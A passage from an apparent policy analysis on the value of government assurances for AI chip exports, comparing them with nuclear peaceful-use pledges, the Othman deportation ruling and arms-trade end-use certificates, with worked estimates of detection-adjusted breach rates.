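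US law also applies directly to foreign resellers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that BIS can impose civil penalties on resellers by itself, but criminal cases require an indictment and extradition. They add that tracking chips through foreign companies may be impractical unless those companies' governments cooperate. An assurance that obliges the host government to hand over company records would therefore raise d for the reseller, which may be more useful than the government's pledge that no diversion will occur.

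### Why states keep their promises

Chayes and Chayes, two lawyers, think that analysis should start from the assumption that states generally tend to comply, not from calculations of gain and penalty. In their view, states tend to comply because recalculating every commitment takes time, treaties are negotiated to suit states' interests, and officials feel bound by the law. The two lawyers attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries, and most of these could not collect the data without help, which a penalty would not have provided.

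Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but explain it differently. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut rehearsals. She finds that its orchestras make no more mistakes than those of a rival district that kept its music funding, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States can similarly choose treaties that require little of them. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the distance between what it requires and what states would have done anyway, and argue that deeper treaties need heavier punishments. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about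 37%.

The historical cases that Downs and colleagues discuss are mixed. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required deep cuts, and Japan broke it systematically. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected. But they concede that some later arms treaties required large cuts and had no enforcement provisions. They suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system had made those cuts easier than they look.

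Oil tankers are the closest case to a chip data centre. Until 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost its operator around $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Both sides of the dispute cite this success, but the reform made breaches both easier to see and more expensive, so the case can't show which change mattered more. It does suggest that a rule about visible equipment is easier to enforce than a promise about what a crew does out of sight.

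For chips, the two explanations fit different failures. A customs office with six staff needs training more than threats. But a government whose data centres depend on Chinese tenants loses business if it keeps a promise to exclude them, while a government with no such tenants loses nothing. Downs and colleagues' argument implies that perfect compliance by the second government is no evidence that the first will comply. This seriously weakens any case for new assurances that rests on the success of old ones.

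### Costly signals

A supplier can also learn from a promise what kind of government it is dealing with, but only if the promise costs a dishonest government more than an honest one. Economists call this a costly signal. Suppose the chips are worth 3 to any government. Opening the data centre to inspectors costs an honest government 1 in staff time and irritation. It costs 5 to a government that has already promised half the racks to a friendly army, because it must either hide the arrangement or cancel it, so only the honest government accepts inspections. Both would sign a promise without inspections, because signing costs them nothing. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that some states joined human rights treaties without seriously intending to abide by them.

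Expense alone does not make a signal informative. If the supplier asks each government to invest 2 in American data centres, both still gain from the deal, so both pay. The investment may raise S, but the supplier still can't tell which government is honest. Refusing inspectors doesn't prove bad faith either, because an honest government may be protecting its companies' secrets.

### The European Court's factors

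In *Othman v. the United Kingdom*, the deportation case about Jordan's promises, the European Court of Human Rights first asked whether conditions in the receiving country were so bad that no assurance could be given any weight. It expected such cases to be rare. It then listed eleven factors for judging the assurances themselves, and most of these factors also apply to exports.

| Factor in the judgment | Use for a chip export |
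|---|---|
| Whether the Court has seen the terms | Carries over; publishing them would also help outsiders to spot breaches |
| Whether the terms are specific or vague | Carries over |
| Who gave the assurance, and whether that person can bind the state | Carries over |
| Whether local authorities will abide by a promise from central government | Carries over, with port authorities and state-owned companies in place of jailers |
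| Whether the treatment in question is legal or illegal in the receiving state | Carries over in part |
| Whether the state belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights | Does not carry over; membership of an export control group is a loose equivalent |
| The strength of relations between the two states, and the record on similar promises | Carries over, though a clean record means little if nobody checked |
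| Whether anyone can objectively verify compliance | Carries over |
| Whether the state has effective protection against torture, cooperates with monitors and punishes offenders | Carries over as the quality of export law, customs work and prosecutions |
| Whether the state has ill-treated this person before | Carries over loosely, as the end user's own history |
| Whether courts in the sending state have examined the assurance | Carries over weakly, as independent review of the licence |

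On legality, the Court is more sceptical of a promise to refrain from something already illegal, presumably because the existing law has not prevented it. Renting chips to a foreign military contractor may be lawful in the host country. The government's promise to stop it would then go beyond existing law, but companies would not have to comply until the government passed a new one.

Abu Qatada, the man facing deportation, was also famous, and the Court expected his fame to protect him because mistreating him would cause international outrage. The disappearance of 60 servers would not attract the same attention. The Court also valued monitoring visits, even though the monitoring group was small and inexperienced. Visits to a data centre may achieve less, because there is no prisoner to tell visitors what happened and the operator can wipe the servers' logs.

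Human rights groups also argued to the Court that neither government has much incentive to reveal a breach. The receiving state would be admitting that it broke its word, and the sending state would be endangering future deportations. An exporting government that has announced a large chip deal has a similar reason not to look too hard for breaches. Its reluctance lowers d even if the wording of the assurance stays the same.

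### How to read a failure rate

Nuclear suppliers, arms exporters and chip regulators have all recorded broken promises, but their failure rates may not be directly comparable because they may count different things. If one assurance covers twenty shipments of chips and one shipment disappears, the failure rate is 5% of shipments but 100% of assurances. An end-use certificate usually covers a single consignment, whereas a nuclear supply pledge can cover decades of trade, so a rate per promise makes the nuclear pledge look worse for the same number of breaches.

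The total by which one divides the breaches is just as hard to define. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone can measure compliance with international agreements in general. They ask how Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should count against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. For exports, a more useful total is the number of transfers that the recipient had both the opportunity and a reason to divert.

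Inspecting only some transfers makes the breach rate harder to measure. If officials inspect 25 of 100 transfers and find 5 breaches, the rate is 5% of transfers but 20% of inspections. The 5% figure is probably too low because nobody inspected the other 75, and the 20% figure is probably too high if officials picked the 25 most suspicious. A transfer may also pass inspection despite a breach. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors allege a scheme to show inspectors dummy servers with fake serial-number stickers.

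One can try to correct for undetected breaches by dividing the known ones by the detection probability. With 5 known breaches in 100 transfers and d = 0.25, the estimate is

5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 breaches.

The correction is unreliable, mainly because d is usually a guess. There were 10 breaches if d is 0.5, but 100, one for every transfer, if d is 0.05. Chance also affects the estimate. With exactly 20 breaches and a true d of 0.25, investigators would find between 3 and 7 about four times out of five, so their estimates would range from 12 to 28. False alarms push the estimate up. If investigators looked at all 100 transfers and wrongly reported 2% of those without a breach, about 13 real breaches would be enough to produce 5 reports.

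The formula also assumes that every breach is equally easy to find. Suppose the 5 known cases all involve clumsy smugglers, while a state intelligence service runs other diversions that are never detected. Dividing by 0.25 gives a fair estimate of the clumsy smuggling but misses the state-run diversions. Estimates for recent years are also too low, because cases take time to surface. *5G CATS* cites two people whom prosecutors in Los Angeles charged in August 2025 over exports that allegedly began in October 2022. An estimate made in 2023 would have counted those shipments as successes.

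These problems affect some fields more than others. Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty make routine and special visits, and the political scientist Xinyuan Dai stresses that treaties differ widely in how they gather information about compliance. Closer monitoring will reveal more breaches. Ten known breaches in 100 transfers, with a detection rate of d = 0.5, imply 20 breaches, and so does a single known breach with d = 0.05. The second estimate is much less secure because it rests on one case and would rise to 50 if d were 0.02.

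## Peaceful-use promises in nuclear supply

Nuclear suppliers have collected promises of peaceful use since the 1950s, and for most of that time inspectors have checked at least some of them. Few breaches are known, which is encouraging only if suppliers were looking for breaches and some of their customers were tempted to commit them.

Peaceful-use promises cover supplies that could help a country make a bomb by either of two routes. The first uses plutonium, which a reactor makes as it burns uranium. A plant must separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing, before it can fuel a bomb. The second is enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, does not go into a bomb, but it lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so a country that has it can make plutonium without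 enriching anything.

### What the recipient promises

The United States exports reactors and fuel only to partners that have signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists the nine guarantees that US law requires from a partner without nuclear weapons. The central one is that nothing supplied will be used in a nuclear explosive or for any other military purpose. The partner also needs American consent before it transfers material to others, reprocesses or enriches it, or stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The partner must guard the material properly and keep it under safeguards for as long as the material is in its possession, even if the agreement ends.

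These promises also cover what the partner makes with the supplies, including the plutonium in spent American fuel. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the United States may demand the return of the equipment, the material and any plutonium made with them.

The agreement sets terms but does not commit anyone to a sale. Before each transfer of nuclear material, the two governments exchange diplomatic notes that bind the partner to those terms for that shipment, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011).

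Other exporters follow similar rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates the export policies of several dozen governments. Under its guidelines, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), suppliers should authorise transfers only on "formal governmental assurances" that exclude use for any nuclear explosive device. The recipient must also promise that anyone it passes the items to will give the same assurances. To pass on the most sensitive items, such as enrichment plants, it needs the supplier's consent too.

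Since 1992 the group has also required full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. Under its guidelines, a recipient whose safeguards agreement with the IAEA ends must accept a new one covering at least the supplied items. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and recipient should devise their own checks, and a recipient that refuses them should let the supplier take the items back.

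The penalties are less definite. The guidelines are not legally binding, though members agree to apply them through national law. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds a country in non-compliance, the suppliers meet within a month to decide what to do. US law is stricter on paper. It requires the government to stop nuclear exports to any country that tests a nuclear device and is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state, but the president can waive this requirement.

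According to the group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), joining a non-proliferation treaty may not guarantee that a state will keep complying with it. Since 1994 a supplier has therefore had to satisfy itself that a transfer won't contribute to proliferation, whatever the buyer has signed.

### CIRUS

Most of these rules exist because of one research reactor, CIRUS. Canada agreed to supply it to India in the mid-1950s, and in 1956 the United States sent 21 tons of heavy water to run it, according to Warburg's *Nonproliferation Policy Crossroads* (2012). India promised both suppliers to use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist, and the reactor, which started up in 1960, never came under international inspection.

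Nobody had defined "peaceful". Engineers at the time hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas, and the United States itself ran tests for such purposes until 1973. India could therefore argue that an explosion with a peaceful purpose was a peaceful use.

The United States objected in 1970, telling India that it would not regard explosives made with plutonium from CIRUS as peaceful, whatever their purpose. Indian officials answered that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, as Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* recounts from declassified papers. At about the same time, India stopped publishing statistics on its plutonium production. This worried Canada enough that its prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India directly against using Canadian plutonium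 in any nuclear device. But India had possessed the reactor and the heavy water for a decade, and neither supplier could make it accept a definition of peaceful use that was missing from the contract.

The suppliers also had limited means of finding out what India was doing. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows how much they relied on personal impressions. J. L. Gray, a senior Canadian nuclear official, returned from a visit in early 1972 convinced that there was "no chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi was prime minister and Homi Sethna ran India's Atomic Energy Commission. An American science attaché suspected that Sethna had misled him. State Department analysts had warned in January that India could probably hide its preparations because Washington gave such intelligence a modest priority. In August, US intelligence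 estimated a roughly even chance that India had decided to test, and its reporting on the subject declined over the next 20 months.

India exploded the device on 18 May 1974 and described it as peaceful. That day a State Department official reviewed India's promises in a cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974). He wrote that if the plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor, Washington had a problem with the Indian government, which read the agreement differently. He also cited a 1972 Canadian assessment that India could easily take enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap. He found "no dissimulation" in Indian leaders' public statements, since Gandhi had said a year earlier that India was studying peaceful uses, including aspects of nuclear explosives.

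So India may have broken its promise, but it had not hidden its interpretation of that promise. The interpretation clearly served India's interests. Kerr (2011), in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, observes that India's 1998 weapons tests leave little doubt that the experience gained from the 1974 explosion went into a weapons programme.

The suppliers' response was uneven. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the Soviet Union stepped in with fuel and equipment. US officials had said in 1972 that any punishment would depend on whether a test violated existing agreements. After the explosion the State Department told Congress that India had mixed the American heavy water with its own, so nobody could establish conclusively where the plutonium came from. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, shows how weak this excuse was. The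 department admitted that CIRUS had started up with only American water, and a reactor of its type loses about 0.3% of its water a year. On a stock of 19 tonnes, that comes to

19 × 0.003 ≈ 0.06 tonnes a year.

Between 1960 and 1974 India would have had to replace about 0.8 tonnes of the reactor's heavy water. About 96% of the water was therefore still American, unless India had deliberately drained the reactor. Because the department was uncertain, it did not have to declare a breach and decide how to respond.

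The lasting response was to change the terms of supply for everyone. Seven suppliers began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They adopted the wording "any nuclear explosive device", which includes devices described as peaceful. In 1978 Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of US nuclear exports. From 1980 the United States no longer supplied India, though other countries took over fuelling the American-built reactors at Tarapur.

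In 2008, at Washington's request, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from some of its export guidelines, and the US Congress approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with India. This ended a penalty that had cut India off from American reactors and fuel for almost three decades. The suppliers lifted it because they wanted India's friendship, even though India had not undone the breach. India kept its weapons and has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers renounce such weapons. Warburg attributes the change to President Bush's wish for a strategic partner who could balance China.

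### Heavy water for Israel

Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which Israel promised to use peacefully. The contract gave Norway the right to inspect, but Norway made little use of it. *Memorandum of Conversation with Norwegian Foreign Ministry* (Fullerton, 1959) reports that in June 1959 a Norwegian official told the US Atomic Energy Commission about a secret agreement with Israel that included safeguards and inspection rights.

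The water almost certainly came from Britain, which had a surplus it had bought from Norway. British officials approved the sale in 1958 without telling their ministers, and they did not ask for a promise of peaceful use. One official wrote that insisting on safeguards would be "somewhat overzealous", the Washington Times (2005) reported from declassified files.

Norway last inspected the water in 1961, according to *A Heavy Water Whitewash* by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel started its reactor at Dimona in 1963 and later admitted using the Norwegian water to do so, the group writes, citing sources in both governments. It adds that Norway asked for new inspections only after the deal became public in the 1980s. Israel refused to let the IAEA inspect the water, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported in October.

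By then an inspection could not have established much. The Wisconsin Project's *Norway's Heavy Water Scandals* reports that Israel had nine tons of heavy water in drums but would not promise that all of it was Norwegian, because it had mixed water from several suppliers. Counting drums also could not show what had become of the plutonium that Dimona had produced since 1963, which was the important question.

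Israel also imported about four tons of heavy water from the United States in 1963, which it put under international inspection and has said it never used. The same government treated similar goods differently depending on whether anyone was inspecting them. The comparison is imperfect, because Israel already had enough Norwegian water to run Dimona and may not have needed the American supply.

In 1986, Norway sold Romania 12.5 tons of heavy water on condition that Romania not re-export it without consent. Romania promptly sent it to an unknown buyer and refused to tell Norway where it had gone, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Reactor in Full Swing*. Norway had no inspectors in Romania and could not have recognized its heavy water by sight.

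### Where the American uranium went

In 1992 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, to report within 90 days on the location of all the highly enriched uranium that the United States had sent abroad. Officials verified the location of 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms still overseas, or less than 7%. Their figures matched the foreign partner's in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight the partner did not answer in time. The officials promised to reconcile the differences, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that nobody had published a further report.

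The 16,000 kilograms had not necessarily disappeared. US officials believed that more than 10,000 kilograms were in fuel from reactors in Germany, France and Japan, and were well protected. The United States trusted these partners but had not confirmed that belief.

GAO traced the problem to the agreements. Most of them oblige the partner to report its stocks on request, but US agencies had not asked systematically. The agencies compared records every year with only five partners, and exchanged figures for each site with only one of those. The yearly report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the report for Euratom, which then covered 27 European countries, was one page. None of the agreements gave American officials a right to visit sites and check security. Partners allowed 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, and the sites met international security guidelines on only about half of them.

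The Arms Control Association reported that the agencies replied that comprehensive tracking would be impractical and unwarranted, and that the Energy Department pointed to the work of the IAEA. IAEA inspections are a serious check on whether material has gone missing, but inspectors do not record which supplier each kilogram came from, and the IAEA keeps its findings confidential. It might be able to confirm that all of a country's uranium is accounted for without being able to tell the US government whether the country has kept a promise about American uranium.

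The agencies' better argument was cost. Because the agreements are reciprocal, a full exchange with Australia would have obliged the United States to report on Australian uranium at hundreds of American sites. But Australia reconciles its records with every partner each year and reports the results to its parliament, so the task is possible for a government that wants to do it. The United States apparently had little interest in doing so. In 2015, Bradley and Tabirian reported in *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* that US officials had not made a security visit in more than 20 years to 11 foreign sites that together held over 3,500 kilograms of US uranium.

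### Two failure rates

Safeguards breaches and broken supply promises need to be counted separately. A state breaches safeguards when it fails to declare nuclear material or activities to the IAEA, whereas a supply promise is made to the country that sold the goods.

Between 1991 and 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found six countries in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements:

| Country | First finding | How the breach came to light |
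|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspectors searched the country after its defeat in the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government reported what the old one had done |
| North Korea | 1993 | IAEA samples contradicted its declaration, and US satellites photographed suspected waste sites |
| Libya | 2004 | Libya gave up its programme after talks with the United States and Britain |
| Iran | 2005 | An exiled opposition group revealed secret sites |
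| Syria | 2011 | Israel bombed a building that proved to be a probable reactor |

The IAEA applies safeguards in about 190 countries, and its board has formally found about 3% of them in non-compliance. Roughly half of the 190 have so little nuclear material that the IAEA excuses them from most inspections. Leaving them out raises the rate to about 6%. Neither figure includes all the known violations. For example, South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, but the board did not formally find it in non-compliance.

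North Korea's was the only case that began with the IAEA's ordinary measurements. The others came to light through war, defection, diplomacy or a change of government, none of which an exporter can count on. The IAEA has since gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, so its chances of finding them are probably better now than in 1991.

Supply promises are harder to count, because no institution rules on breaches. In the cases above, recipients broke or arguably broke four promises: India's to Canada and to the United States, and Israel's and Romania's to Norway. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 US cooperation agreements in force in December 2024, covering trade with 50 countries. India's one breach of a promise to the United States equals about 4% of that number, but India made the promise in a 1956 contract, while most of the current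 agreements date from the 1990s or later. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has counted more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, and four breaches equal about 0.2% of that total.

The 0.2% is best read as a minimum rather than as a remarkable success, because no one checked whether the other agreements were kept. Many of them led to little trade, and GAO found that even the United States often didn't know where its own exports were. Three of the four breaches became known because India set off a bomb and Norway's sale to Israel became public decades later.

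The two counts hardly overlap. India and Israel are not on the IAEA's list because neither has accepted full-scope safeguards. Romania appears in both counts, but the IAEA case concerned a small amount of plutonium that the country had secretly separated in 1985, while Norway's complaint concerned the heavy water.

### Civilian help and weapons programmes

Statistical studies test whether countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, rather than counting broken promises. A typical dataset has one row for each country in each year, listing its nuclear agreements up to then, the threats it faced, its wealth and its alliances. The researcher then estimates how much each factor changes the odds that a country starts a weapons programme or completes a weapon.

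Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries receiving more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in it, especially if they faced a security threat. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk. Fuhrmann argues that leaders with trained staff and working facilities find a bomb cheaper and more realistic, and that a later crisis gives them a reason to build one. On this account, a government can sincerely promise peaceful use and change its mind 15 years later.

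Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, thinks the type of help matters more. *Importing the Bomb* (2009) examines "sensitive assistance", which is help designing a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He found that countries that received such assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and he has disputed Fuhrmann's claim that ordinary civilian cooperation has a similar effect. If Kroenig is right, a supplier can sell reactors fairly safely as long as it withholds the plants that turn uranium or spent fuel into bomb material. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, suppliers should likewise exercise restraint in exporting such plants.

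Nicholas Miller went further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He accepts that such programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also attract foreign scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions, since its power stations may depend on imported fuel. His result does not directly contradict Fuhrmann's, because an agreement to cooperate need not involve a power programme. CIRUS, for example, was a research reactor and generated no electricity.

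All these studies have two problems. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can change the results. A government that secretly wants a bomb also has a reason to seek civilian help, so that help could be correlated with weapons programmes without causing them. Researchers can control for visible threats but not for private intentions. I trust the narrower finding about enrichment and reprocessing, where the mechanism is obvious, more than any estimate for civilian help in general.

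### Promise, inspection or lack of interest

Most countries that kept their peaceful-use promises probably had no interest in building a bomb. A country with a hospital reactor and no enemies would use the reactor peacefully even if it had never promised to. Calculating the compliance rate only among countries that wanted a bomb wouldn't reliably show whether promises work either, because outsiders often discover that a country wanted one when they catch it breaking its promise.

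Inspection seems to have changed how the few states determined to cheat went about it. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria relied mainly on secret sites and left most of the inspected material alone. They had to duplicate facilities at great expense, but inspectors were often looking in the wrong place. This restraint did not always last. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied under safeguards. It had left that fuel alone for years, but now it faced a war and had little left to lose.

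Penalties seem to have worked mainly on governments that needed their suppliers. After India's test, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear supplies from countries that had not ratified the NPT, and Italy, Japan and South Korea soon ratified it. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The countries that started anyway were isolated and had little to lose, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

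Of these measures, the promise alone is the hardest to credit with any result. The CIRUS reactor was covered by a promise but hardly any inspection, and Israel's promise to Norway lost most of its value when the inspection visits stopped. But a precise promise does guide inspectors, and it makes it harder for a supplier that is reluctant to act to pretend that nothing has gone wrong.

### What carries over to AI chips

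The nuclear lessons that apply best to AI chips are about drafting. "Civilian use" of a chip is about as vague as "peaceful" use of a reactor was in 1956, and the exporter should settle its meaning while the recipient still wants the chips. The nuclear practice of exchanging notes before each transfer would also suit chips, because the recipient would have to reconfirm its understanding with every shipment.

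The UAE has made promises about both nuclear technology and AI chips. Its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States contains the usual guarantees and also requires it to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The published part of its promise on AI chips is far more general. American negotiators know how to write a detailed assurance, but they do not always insist on one, even for reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* notes claims that the Trump administration is reconsidering whether Saudi Arabia must accept stronger safeguards or give up enrichment and reprocessing.

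An assurance could cover the models that a customer trains on exported chips, just as nuclear agreements cover the plutonium made from supplied fuel. Enforcing it would be harder. If a plant loses plutonium, its accounts will eventually show a gap, but someone can copy a model without removing the original, so an inventory would not reveal the copy.

A right of return would be easier to exercise for chips than for uranium in one respect. GAO reported that 12,400 of the 17,500 kilograms of exported uranium were not eligible for return, much of it because the United States had no way to dispose of it. A few aircraft could carry the 10,000 chips back. But the exporter would recover only hardware that was a few years older, and the host would keep any model it had already trained. Because the chips may be obsolete in five or six years, nuclear safeguards that last indefinitely are of limited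 use as a template for them.

Physical differences between nuclear material and AI chips mostly make the nuclear inspector's job easier. Plutonium in spent fuel cannot be used in a bomb until a reprocessing plant has separated it, so the supplier has a second chance to refuse consent, whereas a chip is ready to use when it arrives. Enrichment and reprocessing leave particles that inspectors can find years later by wiping a surface, while a finished computation leaves only records, which the operator may control. India's nuclear explosion also revealed its breach, but a government that misuses a data centre need not do anything as conspicuous.

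Chips are easier to track than heavy water because each can carry a serial number and they do not mix. An exporter could avoid Norway's difficulty with the drums by recording the numbers before shipment. But serial numbers would not show which chips had done which work. If the data centre also held 10,000 chips from another supplier, its operator could say that the forbidden model had run on those, and the exporter would be in much the same position as the State Department in 1974.

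Nuclear suppliers could also rely on the IAEA, an inspectorate independent of any one of them. A country that would have resented American officials at its reactors could admit IAEA inspectors instead, and one visit served every supplier. Countries that export chips have no such body. They must send their own officials, rely on the host government's, or accept its promise unchecked. Many of the buildings they would need to inspect belong to private companies.

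## End-use certificates in the arms trade

Arms exporters have no international inspectorate to check on their customers either, and rely mainly on end-use certificates. Unlike a nuclear supply pledge, which passes directly between governments, a certificate usually reaches the exporting government through the companies that profit from the sale. Many problems can arise in that process, before the recipient can keep or break its promise.

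### From the buyer's request to the licence

A factory selling rifles to a foreign defence ministry needs an export licence from its own government, and the licensing office usually asks for an end-use certificate from the ministry first. Some exporting governments supply the form, while others accept the buyer's own. Of the 41 states surveyed in UNIDIR's *Examining Options to Enhance Common Understanding* (2015), 34 gave applicants a form or a checklist.

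An official of the importing state signs an end-use certificate, which names the end user and describes the weapons and their intended use. UN small-arms standards recommend that as few people as possible be authorized to sign, ideally only ministers and their deputies. The official pledges that the end user will use the weapons only as declared, and usually also that it will not transfer them without permission. UN experts investigating supplies to UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement under embargo, noted that a certificate might be no more than a letter on headed paper with a seal and a signature.

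The factory or its broker attaches the certificate to the licence application. A licensing officer should then authenticate it by confirming that the named official holds the post and signed the document. The exporting state's embassy in the buyer's capital is well placed to ask. The officer should also check whether the contents are accurate and plausible. Arms officials call this second check "verification", but it happens before delivery, so it can't show whether the buyer keeps its promise.

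In 1999 Ukraine exported 68 tons of arms and ammunition on an end-use certificate from Burkina Faso. The seals were authentic, but Ukraine overlooked that the certificate listed Warsaw Pact ammunition although Burkina Faso's forces used NATO-standard weapons. The shipment went on to Liberia, which was under embargo, and probably to rebels in Sierra Leone.

Licensing offices have often failed to authenticate end-use certificates. The Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?* (2008) reviewed the ten leading exporters of small arms and could not establish whether they systematically checked certificates before export. Current practice is only a little clearer. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) examined public reports by 70 members of that treaty, which regulates the trade in conventional weapons. At least 61 use end-use documents, but the reports contain few details. Brazil,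 for example, reported that it can confirm a certificate with the importing government "in cases where there is risk". An officer who checks only suspicious certificates will miss a forgery that looks genuine.

EU member states may grant arms export licences only if they have "reliable prior knowledge" of the end use, which generally requires a thoroughly checked certificate or official authorisation from the destination country. The version of the rule adopted in April 2025 adds that member states may also use other tools, such as requiring the buyer to agree to specific verification mechanisms.

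### Company statements and retransfer pledges

When the buyer is a private company, such as a gun dealer, the company itself writes the end-use statement and makes the pledge. Guidelines recommend that the importing government check the statement and then stamp it, but not every government does. The importing government may also issue an import certificate, which confirms that it knows of the sale and does not object. According to the Small Arms Survey, issuing one does not commit the government to any restrictions on the weapons. An exporter who sees a government stamp on a company's papers may therefore mistake the company's promise for the government's.

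In a case described in *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths, 2010), the Bosnian authorities received an application in early 2005 to export 30,000 assault rifles and other weapons, supported by a Swiss import certificate and a company's end-use statement. According to the import certificate, the goods were subject to official control on entering Switzerland. Only 4,272 of the rifles arrived there. Another 11,960 went to Iraqi government forces on the basis of Swiss import certificates, and Swiss customs could not control them because they never entered Switzerland. The broker cancelled his import licence that August, after the last shipment to Iraq and after the legal deadline. He maintains that someone else used the papers without his knowledge.

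Certificates also differ in what they require of a buyer who wants to pass the weapons on. Some buyers pledge never to do so, while others pledge to get the exporting state's consent first. Under the second kind of pledge, an investigator who finds the weapons in a third country also needs the exporter's records to show that it did not consent. Most exporters prefer this kind, and only three of the states in UNIDIR's survey sought an absolute ban. Of the 85 states that reported to the UN on small arms, 57 required prior approval for a re-export and 20 required only notice.

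Small differences in the wording of a pledge can matter a great deal. Until 2012, Swiss certificates did not make clear whether giving weapons away counted as re-exporting them. Most pledges are what the Small Arms Survey calls a "declaration of honour", and the main penalty for breaking one is the loss of future licences. An exporter that wants a legal remedy has to put the pledge in the sales contract, as US law requires for commercial arms sales.

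### Forged, bought, incomplete and misused certificates

In 1992 an arms broker gave Polish licensing officials an end-use certificate in the name of South Yemen, a state that had ceased to exist when it merged with North Yemen in May 1990. The officials approved an export of surplus weapons to South Yemen, but the weapons went to Croatia, in breach of a UN embargo. According to UNIDIR, the official responsible told investigators that the papers had raised no doubts, and Poland did not then check foreign documents through its embassies.

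Forgers can make more convincing certificates by copying a real one. In 1997 Togo's army chief signed a certificate that ended up with a UNITA representative, and UN experts believe it served as the model for 20 forgeries. Bulgaria received 18 of these and exported weapons worth $14 million on the basis of nine of them.

A trafficker can also buy a certificate from the official who is supposed to issue it. The Small Arms Survey reported that a blank certificate from Rwanda cost $200 in 2003. It had the defence ministry's letterhead and an authorised signature, but no date, supplier, contract number or description of the goods. The buyer could fill these in later and photocopy the page for further orders. A certificate from Chad cost $2,000. Both prices come from one observer's experience, so they are weak evidence of what such certificates usually cost.

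At these prices the official signs the certificate but will not vouch for it if an exporting government asks. For a much higher fee, sometimes a share of the deal, an official will also confirm that the sale is legitimate. Calling the signatory exposes a forgery or a cheap certificate, but it makes an expensive one look more convincing. The Small Arms Survey considers the expensive kind much rarer, which may be true, but investigators are also least likely to discover that kind.

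Missing information on an end-use certificate can hide the people behind a sale. Domit and colleagues describe a European state that approved an ammunition export even though someone had blacked out the broker's name on the certificate. In 2016, investigators traced the ammunition to an armed group in South Kordofan, Sudan. The licensing office could not have checked the broker's record without knowing who the broker was, but it could have refused the application until it learned the name.

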